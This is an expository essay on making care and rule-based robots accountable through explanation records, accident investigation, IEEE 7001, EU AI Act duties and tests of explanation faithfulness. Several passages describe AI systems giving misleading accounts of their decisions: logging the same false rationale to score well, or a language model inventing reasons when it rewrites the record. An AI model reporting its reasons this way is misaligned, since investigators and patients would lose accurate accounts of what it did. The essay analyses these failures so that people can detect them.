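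Each code depends on all the earlier records, so changing one record changes every later code. Someone with access to the whole box could still change a record and recalculate the chain. The robot should therefore regularly send its latest code to an outside body, which can later compare it with the chain. This exposes later changes but cannot show that an entry was true when the robot wrote it.

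### Trying the box in investigations

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses a fictional case to show how investigators would combine the box's records with other evidence. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen, and her robot raises no alarm. The box shows that the robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's central hub and had asked aloud for help, a request Rose probably did not understand. It also shows faulty sensor data. Investigators learn the likely cause of the faulty data by interviewing the cleaner, who had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required.

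The investigators then draw a graph of causes. They test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The graph separates Rose's fall, which the robot did not cause, from the missing alarm, which had several causes in the robot, the home and its routines.

The group tried the approach with a real machine in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers acted out two accidents involving a warehouse worker who wore a motorised frame on his arms. A colleague fell during a scuffle with the worker, and later a box fell on the worker. Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, inspected the scene, interviewed the cast and read the data recorder, which had stored 12 values every second.

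All the recorded values fell to zero at the time of the second accident. The investigators correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the frame had lost power; the organisers had disconnected it. But a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros. The investigators later noticed this ambiguity and recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry, like a sensor's "still working" signal.

The investigators had less success with the scuffle. The box showed no movement of the frame's arms, which suggested that the worker might not have pushed his colleague. However, a fault that day had stopped the box from recording the muscle sensors, so they had little confidence in this. They also struggled to interpret the raw data, and thought they would have asked better questions if they had read it before the interviews. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records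 only part of what happened.

This was one trial, and the lead investigator had helped write the 2020 framework. The trial supports recording missing data and heartbeats, but it could not show whether investigators would understand a rule trace, because the frame had no ethical rules.

### Questioning the robot

An investigator who struggles with raw data might prefer to ask the robot questions. *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, by Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, proposes an Oxford-led design for this. The software stores the robot's memories in a knowledge graph, which links people, objects and events. It finds the part of the graph relevant to a question, and a language model turns that part into an answer. Designers can limit what each questioner learns by giving the software a different graph.

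In the group's invented example, a robot arm has injured someone. An investigator asks what the robot was doing, whether it worked alone and whether it saw anyone. The answers show that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29 and that the arm registered an unusual force at 10:34. Each question builds on the time and place that earlier ones established.

The group reports no trial and acknowledges it cannot guarantee that the language model reasons correctly from the facts it receives. Even a true answer could omit a decisive assumption, so every answer should come with the entries it is based on.

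Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, point out that a robot cannot legally testify, although a court may accept its account as evidence. They worry that judges will trust the machine too readily, and that a poor defendant will be unable to afford an expert to challenge it. The expert may also need help from the robot's maker, who may be a party to the case. A rule-based robot makes the expert a little less dependent on the maker, because the expert can rerun the decision from the record, but the inputs still need checking.

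### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The standard IEEE 7001-2021 gives buyers a way to specify such functions in advance. It distinguishes five groups with different needs: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. A robot can therefore do well for users and badly for investigators. (A companion standard, IEEE 7007, provides formal definitions for ethically driven robots, including terms for explanations.)

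At level 3 for users, a person must be able to ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done. A manual would not be enough. In the exercise incident, the robot could have a "Why?" button, and if the nurse pressed it at 10:42:20, she might hear, "I asked Mr Lang how he was because he stopped early and did not respond to encouragement. I have no watch readings and assumed there was no physical problem." At level 4, she could also ask what the robot would do if he complained of knee pain.

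A level specifies what the robot must be able to do, but meeting it does not prove that the robot's answers are good. An answer without its second sentence might still meet level 3, so a care home should also require the robot to report decisive missing inputs.

### Dividing responsibility by field

Suppose the clinic has approved a version of S2 with the one-minute wait for a reply. If a patient does not respond to encouragement and is prone to low blood sugar, the robot skips the question and calls the nurse at once. Mr Lang is prone to low blood sugar, but the robot does not have this information. It asks him the question at 10:42:10 and sends the alert at 10:43:10. The nurse dismisses the alert, and a colleague finds Mr Lang unconscious at 10:58.

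| Field | Entry (constructed) | Question for the investigator | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Prone to low blood sugar: never entered. Assumed: no | Why did nobody enter it at admission? | Care home |
| Inputs | No glucose reading since 10:38:52; watch disconnected | Why did the maker supply a watch that it knew lost its connection near lifts? | Maker |
| Rules | Ask, then wait one minute; version 1.5, approved by the clinic | Was the wait reasonable for a silent patient? | Clinic |
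| Human overrides | Alert dismissed on the nurse's phone, 10:43:20 | What did she see, and what else was she doing? | Nurse and care home |

The record shows whom to question, but it doesn't contain all the evidence. For example, it shows that the watch disconnected but not what the maker knew, which would be in the maker's complaint files.

The investigator can then change one entry at a time to see what the robot would have done. It would have called at 10:42:10, without the one-minute delay, if the clinic had not allowed the wait or if the care home had entered Mr Lang's condition. If the watch had been working, the robot would also have called then, and its alert would have given a low glucose reading instead of "condition unknown". The nurse might have taken that more seriously, but rerunning the software cannot show what she would have decided.

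Failures that cause harm only in combination seem to be common. *AUDITA* (2026) draws on 42 public records of robot accidents, largely from American workplaces. In every incident with several failures, the harm needed all of them. An investigator can test whether a failure was a cause by asking whether the harm would have been avoided without it. In these incidents the answer is yes for every failure, so the test cannot rank them. To divide responsibility, the investigator also has to ask what each party knew, what it had a duty to do and how easily it could have acted. If either of two failures would have been enough alone, the test wrongly appears to clear both. *AUDITA* found no such accident in its records but still models the problem because it is a hard one in law.

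### When the nurse takes the blame

The nurse's dismissal is the most conspicuous entry in the table because it was the last failure before the harm and is linked to a named person and an exact time. The maker might have chosen the watch in an office a year earlier. *Robot Accident Investigation* uses an existing term, "moral crumple zone", for a situation in which human operators take the blame for errors they only partly control. A detailed robot log could make this worse, because it makes the nurse's action easier to prove than anyone else's omission. Some staff may be more exposed to blame than others. *Who Is Responsible?* argues that people may expect already disadvantaged groups to make up for a robot's errors, and blame them disproportionately if they do not.

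Designers can reduce the problem by recording the circumstances of each override. Suppose the nurse had received 23 alerts that morning, 21 of them for disconnected watches on patients who were well. Her decision to dismiss the alert would then look like a predictable result of the faulty watch. The record should also include the exact message on her screen and her own account, if she gives one. It should give names and dates for decisions made away from the ward, including who approved the rule, who accepted the watch for use and when the maker first reported its fault.

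Aviation separates investigations that aim to improve safety from those that assign blame, and restricts the use of safety evidence against individuals so that staff can speak openly. A care home could promise similar restrictions in its disciplinary procedures, but its promise would not bind a court. It could also give the nurse and her representative the same access to the record as the managers and the robot's maker, so that the parties with the most control over the robot do not also control the evidence about it.

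### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act covers only AI systems, and its Recital 12, which guides interpretation, excludes systems that execute rules defined solely by people. A robot that applied S2 to button presses might fall outside the Act. The exercise robot is probably covered, because its motion-recognition software infers facts from video.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which a robot can become in two ways:

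- **Article 6(1) and Annex I:** the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Many medical devices do.
- **Article 6(2) and Annex III:** the system has a listed use, such as recruitment or emotion recognition.

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products under section A of Annex I. A maker whose robot counts only as machinery has to check which section of the amended Annex I covers it, because few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in section B.

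Once the duties apply, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the maker and the organisation using the robot to each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 13 requires instructions that let the organisation interpret the system's output and that cover known circumstances that could create risks. A maker that knew about the watch would find it hard to justify leaving the fault out of the instructions.

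Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the care home to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the nurse had none of these, the care home might also be partly responsible for her dismissal of the alert.

None of these articles requires a robot to report missing inputs, inferred facts, overridden rules or the reason for a decision. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The Act requires a means of overriding the robot but does not expressly require a log of every override, or a log that reveals tampering. A robot could therefore comply without keeping the explanation record an investigator would want.

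Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives a person a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The right applies only to decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover a care robot that is high-risk only as a medical device or machine, but it might cover one that infers anger from a resident's face, since Annex III includes emotion recognition. If a care home withheld medicine because of that inference, the resident would have an arguable claim.

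As AlgoSoc notes, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. It also gives Mr Lang a right to a copy of his personal data, which would include much of the record. It is less clear whether a call the robot did not make counts as an automated decision.

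The Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, may help an injured person obtain evidence from the maker. Under Article 9, once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker fails to do so, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the maker can rebut this. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older robots remain under the 1985 directive. Disclosure cannot recover an input that the robot never logged. The directive also does not govern ordinary negligence claims against the nurse or the care home, which depend on national law.

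### Can a robot answer for a decision?

Legal responsibility stays with people and organisations, but Mr Lang may still want to ask the robot why it waited. Kropf argues in *Should Care Robots Answer?* that this demand can be reasonable. He divides answerability into a subjective part, which concerns the actor's own reasons and justifications, and an objective part, which concerns whether the explanation is comprehensible and morally sound. He holds that people can treat care robots as answerable, although the robots are not accountable as humans are. He concedes that current systems can meet the sincerity requirement only in a minimal sense.

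A paper by Kropf, Spöck and Werner argues that care robots can be suitable targets of "thin blame" without being moral agents, according to the University of Graz's summary, *Kropf, Spöck und Werner* (2026). By contrast, *Robots to Blame?* (2020) argues that robots do not meet the rational conditions for blame, resentment, forgiveness or punishment, and that blaming them is morally wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about what answering for an incident involves. If it means giving the actual reasons in a form that the listener can understand and challenge, an explanation record lets a robot do part of it. *Why care resists coding*, a paper on AI that talks to patients, argues that whoever is answerable for care must also interpret a person's vulnerability, revise their response over time and repair lost trust. It warns that replacing caregivers with AI can leave nobody clearly answerable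 in this way.

In S2, the robot can say that it waited because Mr Lang was silent and its rules allowed him a minute. If he asks whether a minute was too long, the robot can repeat the designers' reason but cannot reconsider it. The clinic approved the wait and can defend it, apologise or change it. "The robot decided" is an incomplete answer to Mr Lang, so the robot should also give him the name of someone at the clinic who can discuss the rule.

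## Testing the explanations, and what they cannot show

An explanation is faithful if it names the facts and rules that actually produced the decision. Mr Lang, his nurse and an investigator all depend on this, but none of them can tell from the wording alone whether an explanation is faithful. A team can check this before the robot is used with patients and after every update.

### Four tests

Engineers use replay to rerun single disputed decisions from the record, but a test of replay should cover thousands of decisions and compare the traces as well as the actions. Matching actions alone are weak evidence because the two readings of S2 select the same clause in four of its eight cases. A replay program that used the wrong reading would still match many decisions.

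As in fault-finding, the tester changes one cited cause at a time to see whether the robot's action changes. The tester has to replace the value, because deleting it may have no effect. For example, if the explanation cites "no physical issue" and the tester deletes that fact, software that treats missing information as false will assume it again, and the robot will still ask its question. If the tester sets "physical issue" to true, the robot calls the nurse instead, which shows that the assumption affected its action.

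A tester can check whether an explanation is complete by comparing it with the software's log of every value the rule engine reads. If a component's reads cannot be logged, the tester can change values that the explanation omits and see whether the robot's action changes. A team can also add a hidden cause, such as a line of code that blocks calls to the nurse after 8 pm, and check whether the explanation reveals it.

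Testing whether an explanation is useful requires people to read it and then do a task. A nurse could predict what the robot will do in a slightly different situation, or an engineer could choose a repair for a planted fault. Either test needs a second group that does the same task without the explanation, a comparison that Krarup and colleagues' trolley study lacked. Some of the robot's decisions must also be wrong, because otherwise the test cannot distinguish readers who understand the robot from readers who agree with it.

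### A scoring example

In this constructed example, the robot explains its question at 10:42:10 by saying, "I asked Mr Lang how he was because he had stopped exercising, had done fewer repetitions than planned and had already had encouragement, and because the room was warm."

| Test | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The record reproduces the action and the trace | Pass |
| Removal | Changing any of the first three causes changes the action; cooling the room does not | 3 of 4 |
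| Completeness | S2 used five facts. The message omits that it was training time and that the robot assumed no physical issue | 3 of 5 |
| Usefulness | Nurses predict what the robot would have done if Mr Lang had reported knee pain | 4 of 10 correct, against 3 of 10 without the message |

The team could remove the warm room from the message and add the training time. The message would then score 4 of 4 for removal and 4 of 5 for completeness, but it would probably not help the nurses any more than before. They can already see that it is training time, but not what the robot assumed about Mr Lang's health. A message should therefore fail if it does not report a decisive missing input, whatever its other scores.

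### What the TRACE results measure

Temel scored the records of TRACE, the framework for a simulated warehouse robot, with three metrics:

- **Evidence traceability** is the share of the factors behind a decision that documented links connect to a sensor reading.
- **Temporal continuity** is the share of the period under review that has no gaps in the record.
- **Decision reconstructability** is the share of decisions for which the log contains the action, the alternatives and a rationale.

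The simulated robot made ten decisions a second in a 50 by 30 metre warehouse. It made 100 decisions in each of five scenarios, including one with a forklift on a collision course. TRACE scored 98.6 per cent for traceability, 99.0 per cent for continuity and 98.1 per cent for reconstructability.

These scores depend heavily on the failure rates built into the simulation. The program cut short 2 per cent of rationales and failed to generate the conditions for alternative actions in 2.5 per cent of decisions. If these failures were independent, 0.98 × 0.975, or about 95.6 per cent of decisions, would have neither. Temel counts 23 incomplete records out of 500, which leaves 95.4 per cent complete. This is close to the estimate but below the reported 98.1 per cent. The paper's much lower traceability figures for three methods of explaining neural networks are estimates based on the methods' design,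 since Temel did not run them.

Reconstructability requires the log to contain a rationale, but not a true one, so a robot that logged the same false reason after every action could score 100 per cent. The software calculates traceability from logged material, so the calculation can miss a factor that influenced the decision but was not logged. A removal test would expose the false reason, and varying the unreported values could expose the hidden factor. Temel acknowledges that the metrics do not show whether investigators find the records useful, and plans studies with them.

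Storage limits also affect what an investigator can find. A robot logging at this rate could produce up to 4.2 gigabytes a day, so the design keeps full detail for 24 hours, then only for flagged decisions. This could lose the evidence of a missed call, as could locking records only after an alert. A care robot can keep full detail for longer, because 1,000 decisions a day at 5 kilobytes each would need only 5 megabytes.

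### Factors that nobody modelled

Suppose Mr Lang stops after seven repetitions because the patient beside him has started to cry. No rule covers other patients, so the robot encourages him to carry on, and the record does not mention the crying, even as a missing input. The explanation would pass the replay, removal and completeness tests, because they compare it with the decision, which the crying did not affect.

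The robot cannot name a factor that its rules leave out, but its records can help people find one. If two records contain the same values and a nurse approves of one action but rejects the other, either she was inconsistent or the situations differed in a way that the rules leave out. The team can ask her which it was. It can also add a box to the override screen with the question "What did the robot not know?"

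Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot may sometimes need to gather information before deciding whether to intervene. In their example, a home robot checks that a smoker knows the risks and then leaves them to smoke. Asking Mr Lang why he stopped could similarly reveal something missing from the rules, though a person might have to interpret his answer.

These measures add missing factors one at a time, but any finite set of conditions leaves something out, so the limit is inherent in the method. Dennis and Fisher accept a similar limit. They think that without an agreed moral theory, reasoning from a set of ethical features can at best choose the right outcome most of the time.

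### A faithful trace of a bad rule

When S2 made the robot encourage a dizzy patient, the trace was faithful but the action was wrong. Dennis and Fisher distinguish errors in implementing the stated rules from failures to state rules that reflect people's values. Replay, removal and completeness tests can find only implementation errors.

Formal proofs have the same limit. ETHAN, one of the systems in Dennis and Fisher's survey, chooses between plans for unmanned aircraft. Each plan is labelled with every principle it would violate, such as a rule of the air or the duty not to hit people, and a written policy ranks the violations. Researchers used a model checker to prove that ETHAN broke a principle only when the policy ranked every other option as worse. The proof could still have succeeded if the designers had ranked damage to an aircraft as worse than injury to a person.

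The best argument for the trace is that it lets people see a bad rule and object to it. This works especially well if the record includes the designers' reasons, which critics found missing from MYCIN. Test cases written by nurses can catch other bad rules before anyone gets hurt. But even with a better trace, people still have to judge whether a rule is right.

### Where the trace reaches the camera

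The trace of Mr Lang's repetition count ends at "motion recognition: 7". The steps before that took place inside a learned model, which has no readable rules to list. TRACE's example goes from a laser scan to a cluster of points and then to the label "pedestrian". The example shows these stages but doesn't explain why the cluster received that label.

The first ethical governor, a module that could veto strikes by autonomous weapons, depended on the same step. According to Dennis and Fisher, its designers assumed that targets would be identified accurately. If the weapon's software had mistaken an ambulance for a tank, the governor could have applied the laws of war correctly and still permitted a strike on the ambulance.

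Dennis and Fisher propose separating an "arbiter", which reasons about logical facts, from the components that produce those facts. A team can then prove properties of the arbiter and measure the accuracy of the other components. When the trace cannot include a reason for a classification, it can still include a measured error rate. Attention maps highlight the inputs a neural network weighted most, but Temel cites research showing that these weights often fail to reflect the real causes of a classification.

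Designers can also rely less on learned perception. A patient could press a button after finishing a set, which would replace the model's estimate with a report the patient can correct. For facts that only a learned model can supply, a rule trace can go back only as far as the model's output.

### Too much to read

De Sanctis and colleagues' rehabilitation robot has nine rules, but a robot that helped someone at home all day would need many more. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether contrastive answers can keep explanations of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents short as systems grow. To explain why an agent chose one action instead of another, the software removes the goals and background conditions that both actions share.

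In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague who has coffee in her office is absent. A contrastive explanation, given when someone asks why the agent did not borrow a card instead, keeps only two of these parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Across 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once full explanations exceeded ten parts.

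Winikoff then showed people six decisions by a pancake-making robot and search-and-rescue drones, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. The analysis covered 104 people. Those who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who read full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drones. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

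The full explanations were not especially long, but they could be repetitive. In one, the robot's reasons for flipping a pancake with a spatula were that the first side was ready, it wanted to cook pancakes, it wanted to make pancakes, and it had a spatula. The contrastive version gave only the spatula, on the assumption that people expected the robot to toss the pancake. Participants preferred the full version here, perhaps because they had not expected a toss and wanted to know that the pancake was ready. Since both systems always acted sensibly, the study cannot show whether short explanations help people notice mistakes.

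A single nested rule such as S2 is easy to explain no matter how many exceptions it has. But if thirty rules could each have produced a call to the nurse, the software would have at least thirty reasons to rank when the nurse asks, "Why didn't you call me?" Overload is therefore mostly a design problem, although a poor ranking could hide the one reason the nurse needed.

### Trust in a wrong decision

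A robot's explanation may persuade people to follow the robot when they should not. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, asked 176 people to watch a video of a home healthcare robot and imagine being its user. The robot announced at 4 pm that it was time for their medication, but they remembered the medication time as 5 pm. One version of the robot only stated the time. The other gave details from its records, including references to an iPad and the family's shared account.

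Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68 per cent followed the robot. The share was 63 per cent with the detailed explanation and 73 per cent without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanation had a clearer effect on whom people blamed. Only 22 per cent of those who received it thought the user had probably made the mistake, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not, and 35 per cent of those who received it suspected that someone else had changed the information. Even among people who blamed the robot, 46 per cent would have followed it and taken the medication at 4 pm. This was not necessarily an error, because the story did not settle which time was right.

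A separate experiment, reported in *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help immediately. The robot told half of them "I'm busy" and the others that it first had to help someone evacuate. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to below 5 in both groups. By the end, it had recovered to 7.89 among players told about the evacuation and 6.21 among the others. The reason was true, but the players did not otherwise know about the evacuation, so an invented reason might have worked just as well.

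In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people's trust in a robot correlated strongly with their satisfaction with its explanations. A team that revised its explanations only to raise satisfaction scores might therefore increase trust without making the robot more reliable.

None of these robot studies compared people's responses to decisions known to be right with their responses to decisions known to be wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right for 75 per cent of the cars. Some people saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

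| Added to the advice | People who followed right advice | People who overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% (not significant) |

The separate assessments and the explanations both made people more willing to follow the advice, but neither made them better at recognising bad advice. People's accuracy still rose a little, because the advice was usually right. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *a* the increase in following right advice and *b* the fall in overriding wrong advice, the change in accuracy is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*. This is negative when *p* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* stayed the same whatever the value of *p*, that threshold would be about 55 per cent for the separate assessments and 33 per cent for the explanations. A care robot may be right far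 more often than that overall, but it may be right less often about the decisions a nurse doubts, which are the ones she is most likely to ask it to explain.

The separate assessments influenced people only when the assessments agreed with each other, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more reliable. A nurse could make the same mistake with "not exercising" and "7 repetitions", which seem to support each other but come from the same camera.

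Other research outside robotics is also discouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that text explanations did not significantly improve how well people matched their reliance to the quality of the advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

Some designs do better. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's advice. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than when they saw no counter-explanations.

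A care robot could follow the same principle by giving reasons to doubt its conclusion only when its evidence is weak. It could say, "The camera may have missed some repetitions. Please ask Mr Lang whether he finished." Nobody has tested such messages on a ward. They could reduce overreliance but would not remove the risk, because even a true explanation can make a bad decision more convincing.

### Reasons added in the rewriting

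Using a language model to reword the record creates another risk. The model might write, "I asked Mr Lang how he was because he looked tired," when the record contains nothing about tiredness. Doğan and colleagues warn that explanations generated after the fact can become "performative rationalisations" that hide disputed values inside a model, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Checks on names, numbers and times would miss the invented tiredness. A stricter design would have the model first select causes from the record by entry number, then write one clause for each. A second program could reject any clause without a matching entry, although it might also misread a clause. Fixed sentences avoid the problem for decisions the team has anticipated, so the risk comes from the rewriting rather than the rules. A team can decide how much of that risk to accept.

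### When a learned planner proposes the actions

In many hybrid robots, a planner proposes actions and the rules only approve, reject or rank them. If the planner is a learned model, the trace can show why the rules rejected a plan, but not why the planner proposed it or failed to propose something better. Dennis and Fisher found that most of the ethical systems they surveyed evaluated proposals from other software in this way.

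*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), which has the same main title as the firefighting study, provides a simulated example. The robot learned by trial and error how to respond to commands, some of them dangerous. It could obey, refuse in any of four styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. In one version, a rule called an "action mask" prevented it from obeying when the risk was high.

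The mask explains why the robot did not obey, but it left six other actions available. The learned policy chose among a blunt refusal, a sympathetic one and a question, and no rule explains that choice. Training also gave the robot small rewards for explaining itself and for using a considerate style. Its sympathetic wording is partly a result of those rewards, so it is poor evidence of why the robot refused.

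The results do not support the abstract's claim that masking eliminates unsafe compliance. With masking, the robot still obeyed and caused harm on 1.3 per cent of dangerous commands in familiar conditions and 8.3 per cent in stress tests, compared with 1.7 and 9.9 per cent for a version without the mask. One possible reason is that the robot received only a noisy estimate of the risk.

In another comparison, replacing the learned policy with a readable rule led to more harm. A robot that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 25.8 per cent of dangerous commands, compared with 0.5 per cent for a learned policy, though the learned policy refused almost twice as often.

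Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked 54 people to rate written scenes in which someone asked a robot to do something clearly risky. Average trust was 6.20 out of 7 when the robot refused and offered an alternative, 6.11 when it refused sympathetically and 2.84 when it obeyed. Every refusal was justified, so the ratings cannot show whether the same wording would also win trust for an unjustified refusal.

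Designers can make the rules explain more of the decision. The record can list every plan the planner proposed, with its score, and the rules can rank the plans as ETHAN does. Dennis and Fisher also mention work on an ethical layer that requests more options when none of the proposals is good enough. With that design, the record could show that the rules had requested a plan to call the nurse and the planner had not supplied one. The rules still couldn't explain why the planner failed, because the reason would lie inside the learned model. S2 avoids this problem because the rule itself supplies all four actions. A team that lets a learned planner choose the exercises should therefore keep the call to the nurse in the rules, so that it is available whatever the planner proposes.
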